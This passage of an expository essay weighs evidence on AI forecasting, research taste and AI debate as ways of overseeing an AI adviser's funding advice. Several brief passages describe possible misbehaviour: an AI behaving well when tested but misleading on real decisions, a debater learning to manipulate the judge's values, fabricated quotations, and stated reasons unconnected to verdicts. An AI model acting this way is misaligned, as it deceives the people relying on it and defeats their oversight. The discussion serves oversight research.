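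"Indistinguishable" only means that the test didn't find a difference. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

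The market questions have a further problem: ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system that mostly copied it would look good even if it had little judgement of its own. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many forecasters did better than that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

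Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 points per question, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

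Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a score of −0.26 for the next season, again too small a gap to be significant. The professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots lowered the team score. The ten best bots did far better as a team than all 274 together, which scored −12.08.

The bots' improvement is well established. Their score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41 that doesn't overlap the one for spring 2026. Nobody can yet tell which team is better. If the real gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

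In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times cautions that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

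These results support the forecasts more than the explanations that come with them. Metaculus tells its own bots to write down, before giving a probability, how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The tournament scores only the probability. A bot could score very well even if its written reasons had little to do with its probability, so the funder would have to check the reasons separately.

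### Where a good record stops helping

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available signs predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice with clear feedback to learn those signs. Chess meets both conditions, while picking shares and predicting politics years ahead do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when there were no reliable signs to learn.

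A specialist in drug trials gets little feedback, and it comes late. If she follows five trials a year, she sees 100 results in twenty years. An AI system can learn from thousands of results in a short time, which may give it the practice she lacks. But more practice doesn't make trials more predictable. If a drug is the first of a new type, the signs that worked for older drugs may mislead both the specialist and the AI.

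Forecasts about AI itself may already show this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Their usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may not suit a field that changes this fast. Or they may have made one big mistake that shows up in every forecast because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

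The funder's question also differs from most tournament questions because it is conditional on an action. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Forecasts of what an action would cause are even harder to test, since nobody sees what would have happened without it. The institute is trying to test them with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the effect the AI system had to predict. The results may not carry over to drug trials, but they could show whether a system that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at causal ones.

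Records for long-range forecasts hardly exist. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the drug trial's results are due in 2030. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years, although good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. An adviser that gives disastrous advice once in every 1,000 cases has an 84% chance of getting through 170 cases without doing so. The funder would need about 3,000 clean cases to be 95% sure that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. Even then, the record is only good evidence if the important cases resemble the others. An AI system that could tell a test from a real decision might do well on every test and still mislead the funder when a lot of money was at stake.

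### Contradictions that show up before the results

Forecasts about distant events can at least be consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether language models give consistent probabilities for sets of related questions. In the table, F is the forecaster's probability, and P and Q are events.

| Check | Rule | Example for the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
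| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | The trial succeeds, or it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | "Fewer relapses on the drug" and "more relapses on placebo" |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | Results by June 2030 and results by December 2030 |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | Recruitment on time and drug delivery on time |

Suppose the adviser gives the trial a 62% chance of success and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of not succeeding. These add up to 107%. If the adviser bet according to its forecasts, it would pay 62 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the trial succeeds and 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so the adviser would pay $1.07 for a guaranteed dollar. The funder can find this inconsistency before the trial has a result.

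Each question should go to a fresh copy of the adviser, as in cross-examination, because in a single conversation the adviser could pass the negation check by subtracting 62% from 100% without thinking about the drug again. The questions must also be logically related in the way the check assumes. A good drug can fail in a badly run trial, so an adviser can give different probabilities for "the drug works" and "the trial succeeds" without contradicting itself.

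A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The adviser could bring the total down from 107% to 100% by lowering the 45% forecast to 38%, even if 45% was the better estimate.

Passing the checks proves even less, since a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes all four. Checks on conditional probabilities would catch this forecaster, who gives 50% to one event, 50% to a second event given the first, and 50% to both together, when the last figure should be 25%.

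Checks of this kind cannot catch forecasts that are consistent with each other but rest on a factual mistake. The adviser's 62% follows exactly from its estimates about the biomarker. If the evidence supports only a 0.4 chance that the biomarker is valid, instead of 0.8, the right forecast is 36%. The adviser could answer many related questions without contradicting itself, and the funder would find the mistake only by looking at the evidence on biomarkers.

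## Research directions and policy advice

A good forecasting record can support the adviser's 62%, but the funder still has to decide whether to pay for the trial. That decision depends on what will probably happen under each option and how much the funder values each result. Advice about research often also includes what researchers call taste, a sense that one line of work is more promising than another.

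### Taking a recommendation apart

Suppose the funder's only alternative is a screening programme that is certain to help 10,000 people a little. If the trial succeeds, the drug will help 2,000 patients a lot, and if it fails, nobody benefits. The funder thinks one large benefit is worth ten small ones, so a successful trial is worth twice as much as the programme. If a successful trial scores 100 and the programme scores 50, the trial is worth

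0.62 × 100 = 62

on average, which beats a sure 50.

The 62% is a forecast, so debaters can argue about it with evidence. The ten-to-one weighting is a value judgement, and so is the decision to go by averages, because a funder that couldn't survive a failure might reasonably prefer the guaranteed 50.

To find out how much of the advice is taste, the funder can ask how low the chance of success would have to be before the adviser stopped recommending the trial. By the arithmetic above, the answer should be 50%. If the adviser says 45%, it must be counting something worth about 5 points that isn't in the calculation. If it can name a specific benefit, such as what a failed trial might still teach researchers about how the disease works, the funder should add that to the consequences with its own probability and worth. If it can only reply that the research seems promising, the 5 points are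 taste. Here they make no difference, because the calculation favours the trial without them.

### Flip points

An estimate's flip point is the figure at which the advice changes if everything else stays the same. The flip point is 50% for the chance of success and 50/0.62, or about 81, for the worth of success. The adviser calculated the 62% chance of success from smaller estimates about the biomarker, most of which have flip points too.

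| Estimate | Adviser's figure | The advice flips if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the biomarker is valid | 0.80 | below about 0.62 |
| Chance of success if it is valid | 0.75 | below 0.60 |
| Chance of success if it isn't | 0.10 | never |
| Worth of a successful trial | 100 | below about 81 |
| Worth of the screening programme | 50 | above 62 |

With this table, a judge can see which disagreements matter. If one specialist gives the biomarker a 0.80 chance of being valid and another gives it 0.65, their forecasts for the trial are 62% and 52%. They can stop arguing, because both forecasts support the trial. A third specialist who says 0.40 would forecast 36%, and the judge needs to find out why that specialist thinks the biomarker is less likely to be valid.

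The funder's values also have a flip point. A worth of 81 means counting a large benefit as about eight small ones. A board member who counts it as seven should vote against the trial, even if they accept every forecast in the adviser's case. More evidence about the drug won't change that vote unless it raises the chance of success above 71%.

Flip points also show which questions are worth paying to answer, because a study is useful to this decision only if its result could change the advice. Suppose a quick study could settle whether the biomarker is valid. If it is, the trial is worth 75 and the funder pays for it. If it isn't, the trial is worth only 10, so the funder chooses the programme, which is worth 50. The average is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50, or 70, compared with 62 if the funder decides today. The study is therefore worth up to 8 points.

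Changing two estimates together can reverse the advice even when changing either one alone would not. With a 55% chance of success and a worth of 90, for example, the trial is worth 49.5 on average and is no longer the best option. The table also covers only the options somebody thought of. If the adviser has overlooked a project worth a sure 65, the recommendation may be wrong even if every figure in the table is right.

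### Asking experts which research is good

Taste matters more when a funder chooses between early research projects, because nobody can list everything that might come from studying a new question. Before relying on an adviser's taste, the funder would want to compare it with something, usually expert review against written criteria such as soundness and originality.

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two committees without telling either committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.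 A similar experiment at the 2014 conference had nearly the same result, with the committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

Some of these papers were close calls, and disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that a committee had marked as borderline. But reviewers did worst at picking a few outstanding papers from a large number, the task most like a funder's. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentations, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. For 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject. Even researchers ranking papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time.

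Written criteria can also reward whatever is easiest to check. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. An adviser that learned from such reviews would probably favour sound but dull projects.

Judges often find it easier to choose between two proposals than to score each one, but they still see only descriptions and may prefer the one that sounds better. Si and his co-authors had earlier found that experts rated research ideas from an AI system above ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), they had 43 researchers carry out the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from humans, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short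 papers about the results. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

The average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.38 out of 10 before anyone tried them out to 3.41 afterwards, while the average for the human ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas. The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. In most cases, scores before and after the work were only weakly related, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them.

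Those ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eleven reviewers assess 96 proposals from six later models alongside 96 human papers from 2026. The AI proposals averaged 58 out of 100 for presentation, close to the human papers' 62.5, but 50 for expected success, compared with 71 for the human papers.

This comparison probably favours the human ideas, because their authors had already carried them out and found results worth publishing. The reviewers didn't know the source of each document, but they guessed it correctly in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals. Some reviewers may have marked a proposal down because it read like AI writing.

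### Predicting how experiments will turn out

Experimental results are harder to dispute than reviewers' scores. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests how well experts and language models can predict which of two competing methods from published AI papers did better on standard tests. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority verdict of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), which is about chance. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on earlier results and able to search older papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the difference may be partly luck. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than chance.

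Wen and colleagues also tried training the model to write out its reasons before choosing. They trained it on its own explanations, leaving out those that led to a wrong answer. Accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 77.0% when they trained it on the results alone. They suspect the explanations were poor because the untrained model was close to guessing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small model was right 77.1% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 71.35% when it also gave reasons, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. The two versions of the small model were trained differently, so the gap of about six points between them doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons on accuracy. The second version's lead over GPT-5 also doesn't show that its written reasons produced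 its verdicts. If they didn't, a funder could check every reason without learning why the model preferred one project.

Predictions in the natural sciences seem to be harder. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts predicted the results of experiments correctly about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust: they were right 5% of the time on outcomes they thought impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models lacked this ability. An adviser that is usually wrong can still be very useful to a funder if it can tell when it is likely to be right.

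Models predict experiment results better when they can learn from earlier experiments in the same project. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 AI research experiments. Giving models knowledge from past experiments raised the correlation between their ranking of untried changes and the actual ranking by 0.27. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models the earlier scores from each project and asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. The latest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

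Scoring advisers on their predictions may reward poor taste, because an adviser can score well by proposing experiments with obvious results. *rTaste* (2026) points out that an agent that does this wastes its budget even if it runs every experiment correctly. Researchers often learn most from an experiment whose result they can't predict. The comparisons between methods are also limited, because a method can win on a standard test that measures nothing important.

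### Waiting to see what succeeds

The remaining option is to wait and see which research other people use. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the one with more citations. Their best version was right 82.7% of the time on a test of 1,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well without that training, at 81.6%. The trained model did as well on papers published after its training data ended.

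They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Three other AI models chose its ideas over those of its untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about praise for untested proposals. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure, since some important papers attract few at first. A model trained to predict citations may learn to recognise fashionable topics.

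Zhong and colleagues compared AI research proposals with the papers a research community went on to write. They gave the models papers published up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. As a benchmark, they measured how closely the human papers matched one another. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for cited papers. The models often chose the same problems as human researchers, but rarely the same way of solving them.

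An AI can match many human ideas without producing good proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. A funder who rewarded matches would also penalise an adviser for a good idea that nobody else had thought of yet. Zhong and colleagues checked for this and found that reviewers gave unmatched AI proposals a lower expected chance of success (47 out of 100) than matched ones (54). This suggests that most of the unmatched ideas weren't overlooked opportunities, though a few could have been.

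*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Eight models chose the next step for existing research projects. They often preferred a different direction from the one the authors recommended, and kept to it when the options changed order, so their choices were not just noise. But agreement with the authors can't show whose direction was better.

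### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI systems' taste by letting them direct real experiments. In each of eight tasks, the system had a problem in AI research, a way to score solutions, and 40 hours on one powerful chip. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would matter less. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

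The models still made some mistakes that experts avoided. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. They did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

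Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing that. They gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents had to decide which ideas to test and what would count as an answer. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the usual six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

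The agents handled all the engineering and started with ideas similar to the authors', but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research. The AI reviewers seemed to recognise bad work, although two bad papers can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

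The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, though a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The contrast is still informative because the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was about 84% as efficient as the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. A model can be good at choosing experiments when it has a clear score to improve, but poor at deciding what would answer an open question. The funder should probably trust an AI adviser more on how to design a study than on which disease to study.

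### How medicine and climate science build up advice

Public bodies gave layered advice on uncertain evidence long before AI systems did. Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The panel first chooses the outcomes that matter to patients, such as relapses and side effects. Reviewers then collect the studies of each outcome and rate how certain the evidence is.

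*Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a review of treatments for swallowing problems after a stroke, shows how the ratings work. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers can lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for problems in five areas:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, when the patients or outcomes differ from those in the question
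- imprecision, often because there were too few patients
- publication bias, when disappointing results stay unpublished

A serious problem lowers the rating by one or two levels. The evidence that the funder's drug prevents relapses might start at high, drop to moderate because the earlier trial was small, and then to low because its patients were younger than the ones the funder wants to help.

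The certainty rating does not by itself determine the recommendation. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that the panel uses a separate process to weigh the evidence across all the outcomes. The panel also considers what patients value, then makes a strong or a weak recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak one means that many would choose differently depending on their values. Low certainty may even be a reason for a research funder to fund a trial, since there is more to learn.

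*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarises several studies and concludes that raters' agreement on the overall GRADE rating probably ranges from "fair" to "substantial", depending partly on their experience. On the usual scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" means 0.61 to 0.80. Agreement between the NeurIPS committees' decisions is about 0.34, so experienced GRADE raters may agree a good deal more than conference reviewers do.

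Raters agree most about bias and imprecision, while indirectness takes the most judgement. This matters for the funder because the biomarker question is about indirectness. The reviewers of the stroke treatments didn't reuse the ratings from earlier reviews, because some earlier reviewers might have been stricter than others. Instead, two people rated all the evidence again using the same written rules.

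The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, distinguishes its confidence in a finding from the finding's probability, a distinction that a single percentage can hide. It states confidence in words, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. When it can estimate a probability, it may also use a likelihood term, such as "likely" for at least 66%. An adviser could similarly call its 62% a low-confidence estimate if the figure rested on one small trial. The funder would then know that new evidence could easily move the forecast past the flip point at 50%.

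Each chapter must also contain a "traceable account", which the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) describes as an explanation of how the authors evaluated the evidence and agreement behind a key finding. A reader can trace a sentence in the summary down to the studies, as a judge follows a claim down to its leaves. But the step from the studies to "high confidence" is still a group judgement, and the account records that judgement without proving it right.

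The IPCC adopted common definitions in stages. At first, each chapter's authors interpreted the IPCC's advice on uncertainty for themselves. A later round of reports was more systematic, but each of the three working groups could still choose between several approaches. The next guidance set out one approach for all three. Shared definitions should help, but only one team writes each chapter. Without a second team assessing the same evidence, nobody can measure disagreement as the NeurIPS organisers did.

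### Who should settle value questions

GRADE and the IPCC make expert judgements easier to inspect, but neither specifies how many small benefits a large one is worth. Proposals for AI oversight differ on whether AI systems should help answer such value questions. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model trained by amplification would learn people's value judgements along with the facts. Buhl and colleagues excluded value questions from their debate proposal.

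There is a good case for letting debate settle disagreements about values, because many of them contain mistakes that a debater could point out. Suppose a funder now counts a large benefit as worth ten small ones, but last year rejected a similar project after counting a large benefit as worth five. The two decisions conflict unless something relevant has changed, and a debater could make the funder address the conflict. Once people have corrected their factual errors and contradictions, they may agree more than they expected. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

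Leaving the choice to people doesn't make it neutral, either. A board member may react differently to "a 62% chance of a new treatment" and "a 38% chance of wasting the money", and would at least hear both descriptions in a debate. The adviser's case also contains many value judgements, such as how serious a side effect must be to count. Nobody has time to decide them all, so if the debate excludes them, the adviser will decide most of them without anyone noticing.

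On the other side, two board members can know the same facts and hold consistent views, yet one counts a large benefit as worth seven small ones and the other as worth ten. Neither has made a mistake for a debater to find. In a debate about facts, a false claim should eventually lead to something the judge can check, such as a figure in a published paper, but a debate about values ends with the judge's own reaction, which both debaters have been trying to influence. An adviser rewarded for winning could learn to change what the funder wants, and no later result would reveal this. The funder also has to justify its decisions to patients and donors, and it can't do that by saying that an AI system won the argument.

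The second case seems stronger for the final choice of weights. To resolve the contradiction between ten and five, the funder could either lower this year's figure or conclude that last year's decision was wrong. Hume's qualified judges are not much help when, as at NeurIPS, different groups of them often reach different verdicts. Debate is better suited to tasks that come before the funder chooses the weights, such as correcting facts, finding contradictions and locating the flip point. The adviser could then recommend the trial to anyone who counts a large benefit as more than about eight small ones, and let the board decide whether it does.

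This works for a single decision with a board to consult, but it is less practical for a model that makes thousands of smaller choices a day. Somebody has to set the weights for those choices in advance, and people can object to the weights only if they are written down.

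## What trials with human and AI judges have found

Most trials of debate since the human debates of 2020 use the same design. Two advisers each defend one of two answers, only one of which is correct, and a judge then chooses an answer. In the usual comparison, called consultancy, a single adviser defends an answer picked at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

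In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, argued about science-fiction stories and judged one another's arguments. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The researchers ranked judges by the logarithmic score of their final probabilities, with a small deduction for every extra round.

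With human advisers, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debater used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

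In both trials, the debaters may have helped mainly by passing on text that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on nine tasks, only some of which had a hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. On the hidden-text tasks, the judges did best when they read the text themselves. So a funder with time to read the three papers that matter should probably read them.

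The same study also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it believed, as a real adviser would. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Judges who already have opinions

Judges in the New York trial had no strong views about the unfamiliar science-fiction stories they were asked about, and 91% of debates began with the judge's confidence between 45% and 55%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong views. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half sceptical. Each judge gave a verdict and a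 confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds reading and questioning one or two GPT-4o advisers, then answered again.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. Much of that gap comes from lone advisers misleading mainstream judges, who moved from the right answer to the wrong one in 23% of their consultancies, compared with 9% of their debates. Sceptical judges' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher after debates, but that difference may be due to chance.

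The two groups of judges were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general beliefs can't have lowered their accuracy much on these particular claims. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting confident mistakes. Of the judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate did better in this trial mostly because fewer judges abandoned right answers.

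Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates in the role of each human judge, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew which person it was playing, and 69.8% when it judged as itself. They see promise in such judges, but GPT-4o agreed with the verdicts of the person it was playing only 66% of the time, slightly less often than when it judged as itself. A safety case that relies on simulated human judges would need a much closer match.

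### When one critique is enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Another copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, as neither copy was assigned a side. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. It saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and there were no hidden texts. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution without a critic.

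The judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
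| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs checked the critic's objections themselves, while the other two judges mostly summarised them. Hearing from a critic seems to have made gpt-oss-20B check less. When it reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the consultancies that the researchers reviewed, but in only 31% of the debates.

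Where debate worked, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Such a judge largely adopts the critic's verdict and will share the critic's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, so a critic finding no errors is only weak evidence that a solution is correct.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw nothing after it reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. A funder who wants help with one decision may get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, at a much lower cost than a full debate. Rebuttals may still matter in training, which this trial didn't measure.

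Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also can't separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability, since the three successful pairs were the most capable. They hope that critics can help with research plans and other work that no program can check, but call this an untested hypothesis.

### Right verdicts and good probabilities

A judge can choose the right answer more often and still give probabilities that are useless to a funder. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. scored only verdicts. The three trials with human judges also scored how sure the judges were, and those scores were better after debate than after consultancy in all three.

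However, those scores were not very good. In the New York trial, a judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so judges would have scored better on average by doing that than by consulting a lone human adviser. Even after debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. In the COVID-19 trial, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

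The scores look worse still beside those of an imaginary judge who ignores how sure they feel and states one probability every time, equal to the share of verdicts that the whole group got right. After human debates in New York, this judge would say 84% each time and score

0.84 × log₂(0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16) ≈ −0.63,

or about −0.77 after the deduction for length.

| | Real judges | Judge who always states the group's success rate |
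|---|---|---|
| New York, debate (logarithmic, higher is better) | −0.89 | about −0.77 |
| New York, consultancy | −1.24 | about −1.03 |
| COVID-19, debate (Brier, lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 |

The imaginary judge scores better than the real judges in every row. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the group's success rate in advance. But it means that the judges lost more by being too sure overall than they gained by being surer of some verdicts than others. Part of the poor result in the COVID-19 trial may come from the confidence scale. Some judges put their confidence below 40 in the answer they had chosen, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers.

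Khan and colleagues had more success. Their judges tended to be underconfident after debates, but their confidence was informative. Discarding every verdict with a confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. The judges had been through several weeks of practice and selection, and they couldn't state a confidence above 95%, which limited the damage from a confident mistake. A funder could copy both measures cheaply.

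### What carries over to the drug trial

In every one of these trials, the organisers knew the answer before the judge did, from the story, a set of scientific papers or the results of a test program. The trials are therefore a reasonable guide to some leaves of the funder's tree. "Did the earlier trial leave out the patients who dropped out?" is much like a question about a story, because the answer is somewhere in a long document and each debater can quote the passage that helps its side. The COVID-19 claims are even more similar, because settling them meant reading medical research.

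There is much less evidence on the next step, getting from what the papers report to a probability. No passage can show which of two probabilities is correct. Even a perfect debate about the drug should leave the judge at 62%, whereas one about a story should leave the judge nearly certain, because the text contains the answer.

A judge who has learned from questions with known answers that a convincing case deserves 90% would do badly here. If the right credence is 62%, a judge who says 90% can expect a Brier score of

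0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.81 ≈ 0.31,

which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% and hearing no arguments at all. The practice that improved the judges in the story trial could therefore do harm if the funder's reviewers practised only on questions of that kind.

The amount of evidence also differs. The stories were about as long as a single research paper, and Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work with a large scientific literature. They add that stronger models may rely on knowledge that no quotation can show. The adviser does this when it compares this trial with thousands of earlier ones.

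The judges in these trials also read the whole exchange, which was short. No judge followed one disputed sub-claim down through several layers, so the results don't test the protocols whose guarantees depend on doing so.

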